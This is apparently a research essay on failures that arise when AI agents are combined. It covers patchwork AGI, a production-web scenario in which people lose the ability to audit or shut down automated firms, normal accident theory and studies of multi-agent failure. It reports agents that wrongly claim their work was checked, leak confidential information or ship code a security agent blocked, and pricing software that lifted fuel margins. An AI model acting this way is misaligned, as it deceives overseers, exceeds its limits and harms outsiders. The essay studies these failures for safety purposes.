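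A collection of agents could become a patchwork AGI gradually, as the agents add skills. It could also happen suddenly, if a person or an automated process introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing and assigning tasks. The agents might not need a central orchestrator if they can borrow or buy skills from each other.

Simple arithmetic shows how an orchestrator could make such a difference. Suppose a task needs ten handoffs, and the orchestrator chooses a suitable agent each time with probability $r$. If one bad choice ruins the task, the network succeeds with probability $r^{10}$, which is 11% when $r$ is 0.80 and 82% when $r$ is 0.98. The agents themselves have not improved, so tests of the agents would show no change. But with $r$ at 0.90, the network would succeed 35% of the time, and developers who had released that orchestrator first would have had warning of the rise. How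 sudden the change is depends on how much the orchestrator improves between releases.

General intelligence may also emerge across a network without a clear moment of arrival. People usually test one system at a time, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that testers might not recognise general intelligence spread across many. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can finish, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable, busy clusters form among the agents. If the change is continuous, a single threshold may miss it, so they would also follow trends.

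The hypothesis therefore contains two of the four claims. A better orchestrator would create a new danger, while slow growth in skills would make the danger hard to notice. Either course fits the hypothesis, so it is difficult to refute. The paper gives reasons why this could happen but no signs that it has begun, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future large-scale network, not present-day agents. A gain in ability would become a failure only if the network used it to cause harm that people could not correct.

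Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks, describe how a severe failure might develop slowly without a smaller one first. In their scenario, software that helps managers make decisions gradually takes over their jobs. Automated firms prefer to trade with each other because they respond faster, and firms that keep people fall behind. Eventually mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are cheap and most people are better off, but auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the web is harmful, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down.

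Critch and Russell present the story as a fictional illustration. In it, some board members are worried before everyone agrees that the web is harmful. But nobody has both the power and the motive to act, so the fourth condition fails, and by the end people have also run out of time. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 Flash Crash in US share prices as a real case in which many firms' programs together did harm for which nobody in particular was responsible.

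They also give a reason for hope. Small amounts of lead in food can cause mental health problems over time, though no one could detect the lead in a meal. Regulators now prevent this by classifying and testing food. But leaded petrol did harm for decades, so lead is an example for both sides. Developers can miss a slow failure in their usual cycle of finding and fixing faults, yet it can still be quite easy to catch once someone has the job of measuring it.

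### Accidents that careful people cannot prevent

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion about much older systems. In *Accidents, Normal*, he calls a system complex when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators don't foresee, perhaps through shared equipment or feedback. He sorts systems by complexity and by how tightly coupled they are. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can cover for an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how it fails. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

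Perrow argues that in a plant like that, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats the safeguards, and the trouble will spread before the operators understand it. He calls this a normal accident because it is built into the system, not because it happens often. Catastrophes are rarer still, because other things must also go wrong, such as the wind blowing a poisonous gas towards a town.

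Experience with individual faults may not reveal the danger of their combination. Suppose a disaster needs four separate faults at one firm on the same day. If each fault is present on 1 day in 100, and the faults are independent, all four coincide at a given firm on 1 day in 100 million. Among 10,000 firms, the disaster happens about once every 27 years. Each individual fault appears at an average of 100 firms a day, and staff deal with it easily.

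The same figures also suggest two ways developers could reduce the risk. Three of the four faults would coincide at some firm about every 25 days, so there would be roughly 400 near misses to learn from for every disaster. If engineers halved the rate of each fault for ordinary reasons, the disaster would become 16 times rarer, even if they had never considered it. Both results depend on the faults being independent. If one model's misreading of a document produces all four, the near misses disappear and the disaster becomes far more likely.

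People may still fail to notice the near misses. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, wrote that such accidents come with signals that look like warnings only in retrospect. American nuclear plants were then sending their regulator about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and he said the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. Loose links between plants keep a fault at one from disturbing the others, but they also keep the others from hearing about it. Ten thousand firms with different combinations of agents could likewise fail to hear about each other's faults.

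Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, concluded that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist because no amount of effort can make them safe. But his own classification supports this less than one might expect. In his account of normal accident theory, he writes that Chernobyl, Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. If so, some of the best-known disasters of the 1980s are evidence about carelessness and poor incentives, not about combinations that nobody could have foreseen.

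Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, applied normal accident theory to AI. They judged AI models to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to tighten, and thought a normal accident would then be only a matter of time. Developers now sell products made of several agents, so the paper's reason for calling AI loosely coupled has weakened.

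### What aircraft carriers can and cannot teach

Other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to escape his prediction. *Organizing for Reliability* traces their interest to groups in which "the first error was the last trial". These groups could not rely on learning from a disaster, which makes them highly relevant to one-shot failures. The main examples were American air traffic control and the navy's aircraft carriers. Researchers found that such organisations put safety first, train constantly, worry about small errors and duplicate important checks. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

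Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research that responds to it. Perrow's theory predicts more accidents in aviation than in mining or manufacturing, but commercial flying is remarkably safe, while mines, refineries and chemical plants often are not. They think he was wrong to assign a whole industry one level of complexity and coupling, because engineers choose these for each design. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. High-reliability research makes the same error when it treats these loosely coupled systems as tightly coupled.

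Most organisations cannot copy the conditions on an aircraft carrier. The people researchers studied there had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work. Carrier aviation had seen only a few major changes in almost 75 years, and in peacetime a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Firms that sell AI agents change their products constantly, don't fully understand the models inside them, and lose business if they stop. The good record of carriers shows that people can avoid disasters without first suffering one, but it is weak evidence that AI developers will.

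Leveson and colleagues also dispute that accidents start with a part that fails. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief, expected signal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed although the legs, the software and the engines had all met their specifications. A spare copy of the same software would have shut down the engines too. Similarly, a second payment agent that checks the first will not help if both receive a form with no field for the invoice's source.

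They recommend removing the hazard or loosening the coupling instead, which can work even against failures nobody has imagined. For example, a firm could limit its payment agent to $50,000 a day without having to predict what might go wrong. Many failures that could have ruined the firm would then be small enough to survive and would serve as warnings. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm an action, which also loosens the coupling as long as the user reads it.

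After a long quiet period, the user may stop reading. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt to reconcile the two theories through this kind of "practical drift". An organisation starts out careful, but its good record makes people complacent, and they depart from the written procedures to save time. When an emergency requires them to act together, they are no longer prepared. The same reconciliation is also somewhat reassuring, because an accident that is inevitable in the long run hardly matters if it is so rare that the system will be retired long before it is due.

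### Ten thousand dollars or ten billion

An invented example shows how much can turn on this. Suppose combined AI systems cause 1,000 small failures a year at $10,000 each, a loss of $10 million. Engineers correct 90% of them, which leaves $1 million a year. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance each year of a failure that costs $10 billion, and that the engineers' repairs do nothing to prevent it. Its expected cost is

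$$\frac{1}{100} \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$100\text{ million a year.}$$

The rare failure then accounts for $100 million of the remaining $101 million, or 99%. On these figures, even fixing every small failure would barely change the total.

The repairs have little effect on this result, because the rare failure already made up 91% of the expected loss before the engineers fixed anything. The result depends almost entirely on the probability assumed for the rare failure. The table shows this by changing only that probability, keeping the cost of the large failure at $10 billion and the loss from uncorrected small failures at $1 million.

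| Chance of the large failure each year | Its expected cost per year | Share of remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 1% |

A few years of experience aren't enough to determine which row is right. If the chance of such a failure is 1 in 100 a year, there is a 95% probability of seeing none in five years. If it is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 99.95%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 49% after five years without a failure. Even at that rate, it would take around 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Quiet years therefore don't prove that ordinary engineering is safe, and this example doesn't prove danger either, because the 1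 in 100 rate was an assumption.

The other assumption is that repairing small failures doesn't change the chance of the large one. If those repairs also made the large failure 90% less likely, its expected cost would fall from $100 million to $10 million a year, which would still be most of the remaining cost. If the large failure needed four independent faults at once, and engineers made each fault 90% less likely, its chance would fall by a factor of 10,000. Its expected cost would then be $10,000 a year, about 1% of the remaining cost. Researchers can investigate shared causes without waiting three centuries by taking known failures and working out which faults a much larger one would need.

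Even if the large failure accounted for 99% of expected losses, that would not settle where researchers should work, because they may be unable to do anything about it. A research programme that cut its probability by 1% of the current value would be worth $1 million a year if the annual chance of the failure were 1 in 100, as much as eliminating every remaining small failure. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the programme would be worth $10,000 a year, about the cost of one small failure.

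## How often multi-agent systems fail, and whether the failures are seen and fixed

Developers can learn from failures only if the failures happen often enough and somebody notices them. Since 2025, researchers have collected thousands of records of multi-agent systems at work, so we can now test whether both conditions hold, at least for small failures. The systems fail often, but many failed runs end normally and produce a finished program or report with nothing marking it as wrong.

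### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

Much of the later work builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source multi-agent frameworks. A trace is the full record of one run, including the agents' messages and actions. In two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, the agents take roles in a simulated software company, such as programmer and reviewer. In another, built on a test environment called AppWorld, a supervisor passes requests to agents that each operate one app, such as email. A run counted as a failure if the system did not achieve the goal of its task, and failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

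Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of failure types and named new ones as they found them. Three experts then independently labelled the same small sets of traces and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed, reaching a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. In a comparison with expert labels, o1 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts agreed with 83% of the failures it marked.

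The researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. The shares in the table are percentages of all labelled failures, not of runs. The last column is a rough judgement and does not come from the study.

| Group | Failure | Share | Would a developer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% | Can pass as success |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% | Depends |
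| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Yes, from time and cost |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Depends |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Yes, from time and cost |
| Between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Yes |
| | Goes ahead without asking for clarification | 6.8% | Can pass as success |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Depends |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% | Depends |
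| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Can pass as success |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Depends |
| Checking | Stops too early | 6.2% | Depends |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | Can pass as success |
| | Checks wrongly | 9.1% | Can pass as success |

Sorted this way, about 30% of the failures would soon show up as wasted time or a large bill, and about 38% could easily pass as success. The remaining 32% could be either obvious or easy to miss. For example, an agent that drifts from its task may produce obvious nonsense or a good answer to the wrong question.

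Failure rates depend heavily on the task. When the same researchers later ran AG2, one of the frameworks, on a set of school maths problems, it got only about 15% wrong, far below the 41% at the bottom of their earlier range. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the failure rate at a firm that processes invoices.

The study also doesn't show how many of these were composition failures, because the researchers did not run each agent alone on the same input. An agent working alone can also repeat itself or ignore a requirement. Even in the group of failures between agents, the most common kind is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its actions. Excluding that kind reduces the group from 32% of labelled failures to 19%.

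Most of the runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Others used GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Developers have since replaced all of these with much stronger models, so the failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. The list of failures remains more relevant, because newer studies still find many of the same problems.

### Failures that end like successes

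One team of ChatDev agents wrote a chess program. The reviewing agents made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but none tested it against the rules of chess, and the team delivered an unusable program. In another case, a user asked for a word game that would pick a new word each day without using a fixed list, and ChatDev delivered one with a fixed list. A player would discover the broken chess game within minutes, but might not suspect the word list until words began to repeat.

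Cemri and colleagues found mistaken checks even in successful runs with ChatDev and MetaGPT, at a rate of 17% to 20%, compared with 25% to 28% in failed runs. The groups appear to contain only 10 to 20 runs each, so the difference may be due to chance. By contrast, an agent's failure to recognise when to stop appeared only in failed runs.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same labels to agents with newer models and finds a wider gap between failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones contained a mistaken check. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. A mistaken check is therefore a strong sign that a run has failed, but a developer can find one only by checking the work again.

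A study of bug reports is more reassuring. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Mehil Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 public software projects for building or running agents. Invalid data, interrupted runs, unhandled errors, failed builds and failed installations made up 72% of the recorded symptoms. Developers notice most of these at once because something stops working. Only 7% of the symptoms were odd behaviour by an agent, which often happens without a crash.

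This is largely because the researchers drew the faults from 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes, so somebody had already noticed and dealt with every fault in the sample. If a payment agent paid false invoices for a year and nobody complained, that fault would not be in the sample. The study is good evidence that developers repair many noticeable faults, as defenders of ordinary engineering expect, but it can't show what share of all faults developers find.

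The researchers also surveyed 145 people who work with agents, and some of their comments suggest what the sample misses. One developer wrote that many failures are output that looks correct but is logically wrong, rather than syntax errors. Another considered coordination between agents a bigger problem than the failure of individual tools. A few comments can't show how common such failures are, but the sample itself includes bugs that hide other bugs, such as one in a database project where the software did not report errors that occurred while it was deleting data.

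The most recent evidence concerns agents that work for different people or firms. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, gave each agent documents and instructions that the others could not see. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, such as legal work, software releases and contract negotiations. The agents ran on 2026 models, among them Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. From the records, the researchers identified 20 kinds of failure in four groups:

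- failing to find or make use of other agents
- keeping inconsistent records
- not checking claims
- acting against the interests of one's own side or the rules

This list is meant to exclude general model errors and keep only failures that arise because the agents are separate, so it is closer to a list of composition failures than the Berkeley list is.

Some of these failures are easy to notice. Teams sometimes kept sending each other questions and never submitted their work. In one purchase dispute, an agent recorded that two tracking numbers conflicted but held the buyer's money indefinitely instead of refunding it, which a real buyer would complain about.

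Other failures look like completed work. An agent on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent had it and the first agent had never asked for it. A lead agent reported that four outlets agreed, relying on text another agent had quoted from websites without opening any of the sites itself. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation.

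Standard scoring can miss such failures. In a dispute over a service outage, the vendor's agent and the client's agent filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome, even though the vendor's agent had told the client confidential information about the cause of the outage. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic labelling, and they claim only that these failures occur, not how often.

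Agreement between agents can also hide an error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Such a forecast looks the same as a good one until the event happens. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, also finds that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal. Firms that share a system can't learn from each other's experience of such failures until somebody recognises one.

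### What the repairs gained

The Berkeley researchers tried to repair two of the systems they had studied. In ChatDev, the agent playing the product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with every requirement. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only the more senior agent could end a conversation, and told the reviewers to look for unusual cases. ChatDev then completed 11 of 32 programming tasks instead of 8. In a separate repair, they changed the architecture so that work went back for revision until the technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, and ChatDev completed 13 tasks.

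These gains of 9 and 16 percentage points amount to three and five more tasks out of 32, and some of that could be luck. ChatDev still failed 19 tasks after the better repair. On a standard coding test where ChatDev already did well, the new architecture raised its score only from 89.6% to 91.5%. Cemri and colleagues conclude that isolated repairs like these are not enough.

The AG2 tests used 200 maths problems, and each test was repeated six times. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a checking step raised the score from about 85% to 90%, but replacing the two original agents with three specialists produced no reliable gain. With GPT-4o, each repair raised the score from about 84% to 89%. The value of a repair can thus depend on the model, so a developer who changes the model needs to test old repairs again.

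The researchers also counted labelled failures before and after each repair. In both systems, the new architecture reduced them more than the new prompts did, but in AG2 it never produced more correct answers than the new prompt. A developer who tracked only labelled failures would have chosen the new architecture for AG2, even though it was no better for users.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), an engineer's review of this research, concludes that better prompts can fix many faults in system design, but that failures between agents need changes in structure. The reason given is that agents are bad at judging what other agents need to know. Better prompts don't always fix design faults, though. The user who wanted a word game without a fixed list still got one with a fixed list after making the request more explicit. Prompts can also fix some failures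 between agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents do contact a colleague about a missing document when the prompt names it, but this only helps if the developer already knows which document is missing.

Preventing unchecked claims seems to require changing the system's structure. In the same experiments, claims were checked only when the system enforced it, for instance by automatically comparing results and rejecting any that did not match. For the false invoice, the equivalent is software that refuses any payment without a matching purchase order. A prompt telling the payment agent to be careful still leaves the decision to an agent that tends to accept what it is told.

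Changing the architecture can also replace one type of failure with another. Cemri and colleagues gave ChatDev and MetaGPT the same coding tasks, and the table shows how many of 100 runs contained each failure. CodeLlama is the older and smaller of the two models.

| Failure | ChatDev with CodeLlama | ChatDev with Qwen | MetaGPT with CodeLlama | MetaGPT with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a requirement | 76 | 35 | 94 | 12 |
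| Repeats finished steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Does not recognise when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Checks incompletely or not at all | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |
| Checks wrongly | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |

With Qwen, ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and MetaGPT in 3. But MetaGPT checked its work incompletely in 51 runs, and ChatDev in 16. A developer who switched from ChatDev to MetaGPT would see shorter runs and might not notice that the checking had got worse. This is a mild, accidental version of the hidden problems Wentworth worries about.

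The better model helped in every row. It sharply reduced the number of runs that ignored a requirement. However, it barely reduced repeated steps in ChatDev or incomplete checks in MetaGPT, which suggests that those failures come more from the framework than from the model.

### Do failures become rarer, and do repairs last?

None of these studies ran the same frameworks on the same tasks with each new generation of models, so they give only hints of how far failure rates have fallen. In one framework that *MASLab* (2025) examined, agents running on an older open model often replied in the wrong format, and the system could not produce an answer. These errors made up more than half of the failures on two tests and about a fifth on another. They are noticeable and well defined, and newer models have probably made them less common.

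Stronger models may do less to prevent failures caused by misplaced trust. Meiklejohn describes the MAS-FIRE experiments, in which researchers deliberately inserted faults into multi-agent systems. When they told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally, the system's robustness score was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 is the stronger model by most measures, and Meiklejohn thinks it did worse because it follows instructions more strictly, including bad ones. Systems that go back over their work scored between 79% and 91%, higher than systems that pass it down a line. The 2026 models in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues still did not recheck each other's claims, so progress seems more dependable for failures that developers can see than for those mistaken for success. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments differ in almost every other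 respect.

Even a good repair can stop working when something around it changes. Shah and colleagues classified more than a third of the causes they recorded as problems with outside software libraries, interfaces to models, or other outside services. In one case, OpenAI updated the software that developers use to call its models, which made a timeout setting in the AutoGen framework invalid. Agents' requests then failed, although nobody had changed AutoGen's code. That fault was easy to notice, but it would be harder to notice a model update that made a reviewing agent slightly more likely to approve faulty work.

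Nobody in these studies followed a repaired system for months to see whether the failure came back. Meiklejohn lists long-term failure records among the things the field still lacks. The evidence so far shows that developers can reduce failures when they test a repair, which is less than the engineering loop requires.

### From the symptom back to the agent that erred

In one AppWorld run, the agents repeatedly failed to log in to an app. The phone agent had the required username format but never sent it to the supervisor agent, which never requested it. The record contains every rejected login, but an engineer has to work out which missing message would have prevented them.

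Information can be missing because the sender withheld it, the receiver ignored it, or the software cut it from the conversation history. Each cause needs a different repair. Cemri and colleagues list these failures separately but warn that an automatic labeller may confuse failures with similar symptoms. *MAESTRO* reports that different models disagreed about why a run had failed, even when they judged the same answer by the same definitions.

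Failures are harder to diagnose when an early error passes through several agents before anything stops, because the error message may by then have lost the details of what went wrong. In the faults that Shah and colleagues examined, 26 of 28 failed installations came from problems with outside libraries, so a developer who saw that symptom could guess the cause. Odd behaviour by an agent was much less informative, since its most common cause, errors in tracking the system's own state, accounted for only 12 of 24 cases.

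An engineer can look for the cause of a failure by changing one message, rerunning the system and checking whether the failure disappears. But Mirto and colleagues point out that agents may behave differently each time, even from the same starting point. Each change therefore needs several repeats. Testing one change to each of 40 messages, with 10 runs per change, takes 400 runs.

That search can still miss the cause if either of two messages was enough to produce the harm. Suppose the research agent and the writing agent both tell the payment agent that a manager has approved an invoice. Correcting one message leaves the other in place, and the payment still goes out. The engineer would have to change messages two at a time. Forty messages form

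$$\frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 780$$

pairs, which means 7,800 runs. An engineer who understands the system can rule out most pairs, but for that the engineer needs some idea of what the agents did wrong.

In the false-invoice case, one firm owns all the agents and can read all their messages. If the printing company's own agent had sent the wrong account number, part of the explanation would be in that company's records. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that an outsider can't tell an agent's honest mistake about a missing document from deliberate deception without records of what the agent could see. Firms in a dispute may be reluctant to share those records.

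Researchers have the same trouble with commercial products. The Berkeley team tested Manus, a commercial agent that completed 60% of their programming tasks, but could not include it in their collection because they lacked full records of its runs. Manus's developer may have had those records. Outsiders usually have to rely on a firm's own account of whether it has found the cause of a failure.

Checking runs for failures costs less than it used to. The six Berkeley experts spent more than 120 hours between them on 150 traces, while o1 labelled traces for an average of about $1.80 each. At that price, a firm could afford to screen a large sample of its runs. It would still need people to examine the serious cases, because a labeller that misses 23% of ordinary failures may well miss an unfamiliar one.

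### Failed tasks and serious harm

These studies mostly measure whether a system completed its task, which is a poor measure of harm. An agent that completes its task by approving a payment to a criminal may count as a success, even though it does far more damage than a chess program that doesn't work. In one scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent told a release agent to block a malicious software package, but the release agent shipped the code anyway. In a real firm that could harm every customer, but it would count as one failure, the same as a late report.

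*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments on agents that delegate tasks down a hierarchy. In some hierarchies, agents in longer chains of delegation completed more of their tasks but also broke more rules about what they were allowed to do. A developer who judged the system only by completed tasks would think it had improved.

There are also too few runs to learn much about rare events. If researchers had watched 2,500 independent, realistic runs for severe harm and seen none, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/2{,}500$, or 1 in 830. A severe failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 tasks would probably not appear in a study of this size, but it would happen about ten times a day if 10,000 firms each gave their agents 100 tasks a day.

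The studies are still relevant to severe failures because they show that several of the conditions for a disaster, such as unchecked claims, lost information and warnings that nobody has to obey, already occur in harmless settings, where researchers can study them now. But counting failed coding tasks can't establish whether a severe failure would have the same causes.

Records from deployed systems could show how often multi-agent systems fail, but firms would have to collect them differently. Pan and colleagues note that incident reports rarely include how much the systems were in use, so nobody can turn the number of incidents into a rate. Suppose a vendor records 40 failures in March, when its agents handle 2 million tasks, and 60 in September, when they handle 10 million. Failures have risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 6 per million tasks. Pan and colleagues therefore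 call for registries that publish how many systems are in use and how much work they do, along with standard severity classes.

To test whether developers notice failures and fix them, each record would also need to include the version of every component, how long the failure went unnoticed, who found it, what caused it, how it was repaired, and whether it returned. The records should include near misses too. They would still miss silent failures unless firms rechecked a random sample of the tasks they had counted as successes. If 20 of 1,000 such tasks were wrong, the rate of silent failure among apparent successes would be about 2%.

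After a few years, researchers could take each severe failure and search the earlier records for a minor one with the same cause. If they usually found one, and the severe failure had happened because developers were slow to fix it, the remedy would be to fix minor failures faster. If they rarely found one even in careful records, Wentworth's argument would apply to composition failures too.

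## Whether the party that can fix a failure pays for it

A developer may know about a fault and still be slow to fix it because somebody else pays for the damage. The commercial argument for ordinary engineering depends on the firm that can repair a failure also bearing its cost, as it does with the false invoice. But a failure can harm outsiders, and it can earn money for the firm that causes it.

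A simple inequality covers all three cases. Suppose a fault will cause losses of $L$ over the next year, and repairing it costs $K$. If the firm that can make the repair bears a share $s$ of the losses and considers only money, it makes the repair when

$$sL > K.$$

Suppose the total losses $L$ are $100,000 and the repair cost $K$ is $20,000. A firm that bears all the losses makes the repair. A firm that bears a tenth of them would save only $10,000, so it leaves the fault alone, even though the repair would prevent losses of five times its cost. If a firm profits from the failure, its share $s$ is negative, and it would not make even a free repair.

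### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

In 2017, software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations. It uses costs, sales and rivals' prices, and learns from the results of its earlier decisions. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018 to study the software's effect on margins (the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price).

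Stations do not announce when they start using such software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. For each station, they found the week with the sharpest break in how often it changed its price, in how large the changes were, and in how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, about 30% of stations, and more than half of them changed in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from about six changes a day to nine.

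Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, so comparing them directly with other stations could be misleading. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects adoption but should not otherwise affect the station's margin. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, and that decision should not depend on conditions at any one station.

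| Situation | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no rival in its postcode | No statistically significant change |
| Adopter with at least one rival | Up 0.9 cents a litre, or 11% |
| Two-station market, one adopts | No change |
| Two-station market, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or 38% |

Stations without rivals did not gain from the software, which suggests that it weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand or wholesale prices better, those stations should have gained too.

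Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the programs. Stations there became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Such matching makes undercutting pointless, because a station that cuts its price wins customers only until its rival responds. If the rival matches a two-cent cut within a minute rather than an hour, the station gains almost no customers, and both earn two cents less on every litre. Assad and colleagues infer that the programs learned this from experience.

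The 38% figure rests on only about 100 markets. In most of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets, neither station adopted or only one did. The economists also never saw the software. But the main result held when the method changed considerably. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that dropped the size of price changes as a sign of adoption and added responses to crude oil prices and local weather. It counted about 20% of stations as adopters and found that margins rose by roughly 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted. In the published article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again report that margins in such markets rise only if every station adopts.

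The stations may not have been colluding in the usual sense, but drivers pay the higher price either way. A theoretical model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that firms with fast automatic pricing can sustain collusive prices without the traditional collusive strategies.

### A harm that looks like success

No engineer would have received an error report about this, because the software's task was to increase profit, and profit increased. A station manager would have seen the margin rise from about 8.4 cents a litre to 11.6 and renewed the subscription. According to Clark and Ershov, the software's developers say that most customers let it run without human intervention, so the station may have had nobody who set prices and could notice a change in how they moved.

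Drivers could see the pump price but not what it would have been without the software, which the economists could estimate only by comparing hundreds of markets. Prices rose by about 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted the software, so a driver who bought 50 litres a week would have paid about €104 more a year. Few people would investigate a loss that small, although 10,000 such drivers would together lose about €1 million a year.

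The developer's own tests might also have missed the rise. A trial at one station would have shown no rise in the market's margins, and a trial at both would have shown none for about a year. The case therefore fits the definition of a composition failure unusually well. Markets with a single adopter showed no rise, so either station could probably have brought prices down simply by returning to a human price setter, but neither had any reason to do so.

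A vendor may be aware of such an effect. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes an executive at RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents. When an interviewer asked what part the software had played in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville, the executive replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." The remark shows that a vendor can believe its software is raising rents without treating that as a fault, though it doesn't prove that the software caused the increase.

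Clark and Ershov say that a firm that adopts pricing software without any agreement with its rivals would not break competition law in most countries. They suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any program that keeps prices high by retaliating against price cuts. Such tests could work even though the firms have no wish to find the problem.

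High petrol prices are far from a catastrophe, and people can recover from them. The German evidence shows that firms may leave a harmful interaction in place for years if they profit from it, but we can infer little from it about how severe such interactions could become.

### When each firm holds part of the record

Failures that harm outsiders can go unfixed even if nobody intends to profit from them. Suppose a hospital's billing agent sends an insurer a claim for $3,000. The insurer's agent requests one more document through a web portal that the hospital's agent doesn't check. After 30 days the insurer's agent closes the claim, as its rules require. The hospital's agent passes the unpaid bill to a collection company. That company's agent reports the patient to a credit bureau, and a bank then refuses her a mortgage.

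The hospital's records show an unpaid claim, the insurer's show an unanswered request, and the collection company's show a debt that looks valid. None of these records contains an error. The patient knows that something has gone wrong, but she can't read any of the records. The insurer has saved $3,000, and no firm is responsible for how the three agents behave together.

Reid and colleagues sort combined AI systems by who governs them. When a single organisation controls every agent, it can inspect and change the whole system. When several organisations share a platform and a set of rules, none of them can do this alone, and their conflicting interests cause new failures. When agents meet on the open internet with no common authority, failures can appear across a whole population of agents, and repairs increasingly require collective action.

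A repair at one firm may help very few of the people at risk. If 200 hospitals deal with 20 insurers, 4,000 pairs of firms can lose a claim in this way. A hospital that makes its agent check the portals repairs its own 20 pairs, or 0.5% of the total. An insurer that sends its requests where hospitals will see them repairs 200 pairs, or 5%. Drexler's $1/N$ bound assumed that one developer could repair every agent after the first error. Here, that is possible only if all the hospitals bought their billing agents from the same vendor. Otherwise, the insurers can make the largest repairs, but they save money when claims lapse.

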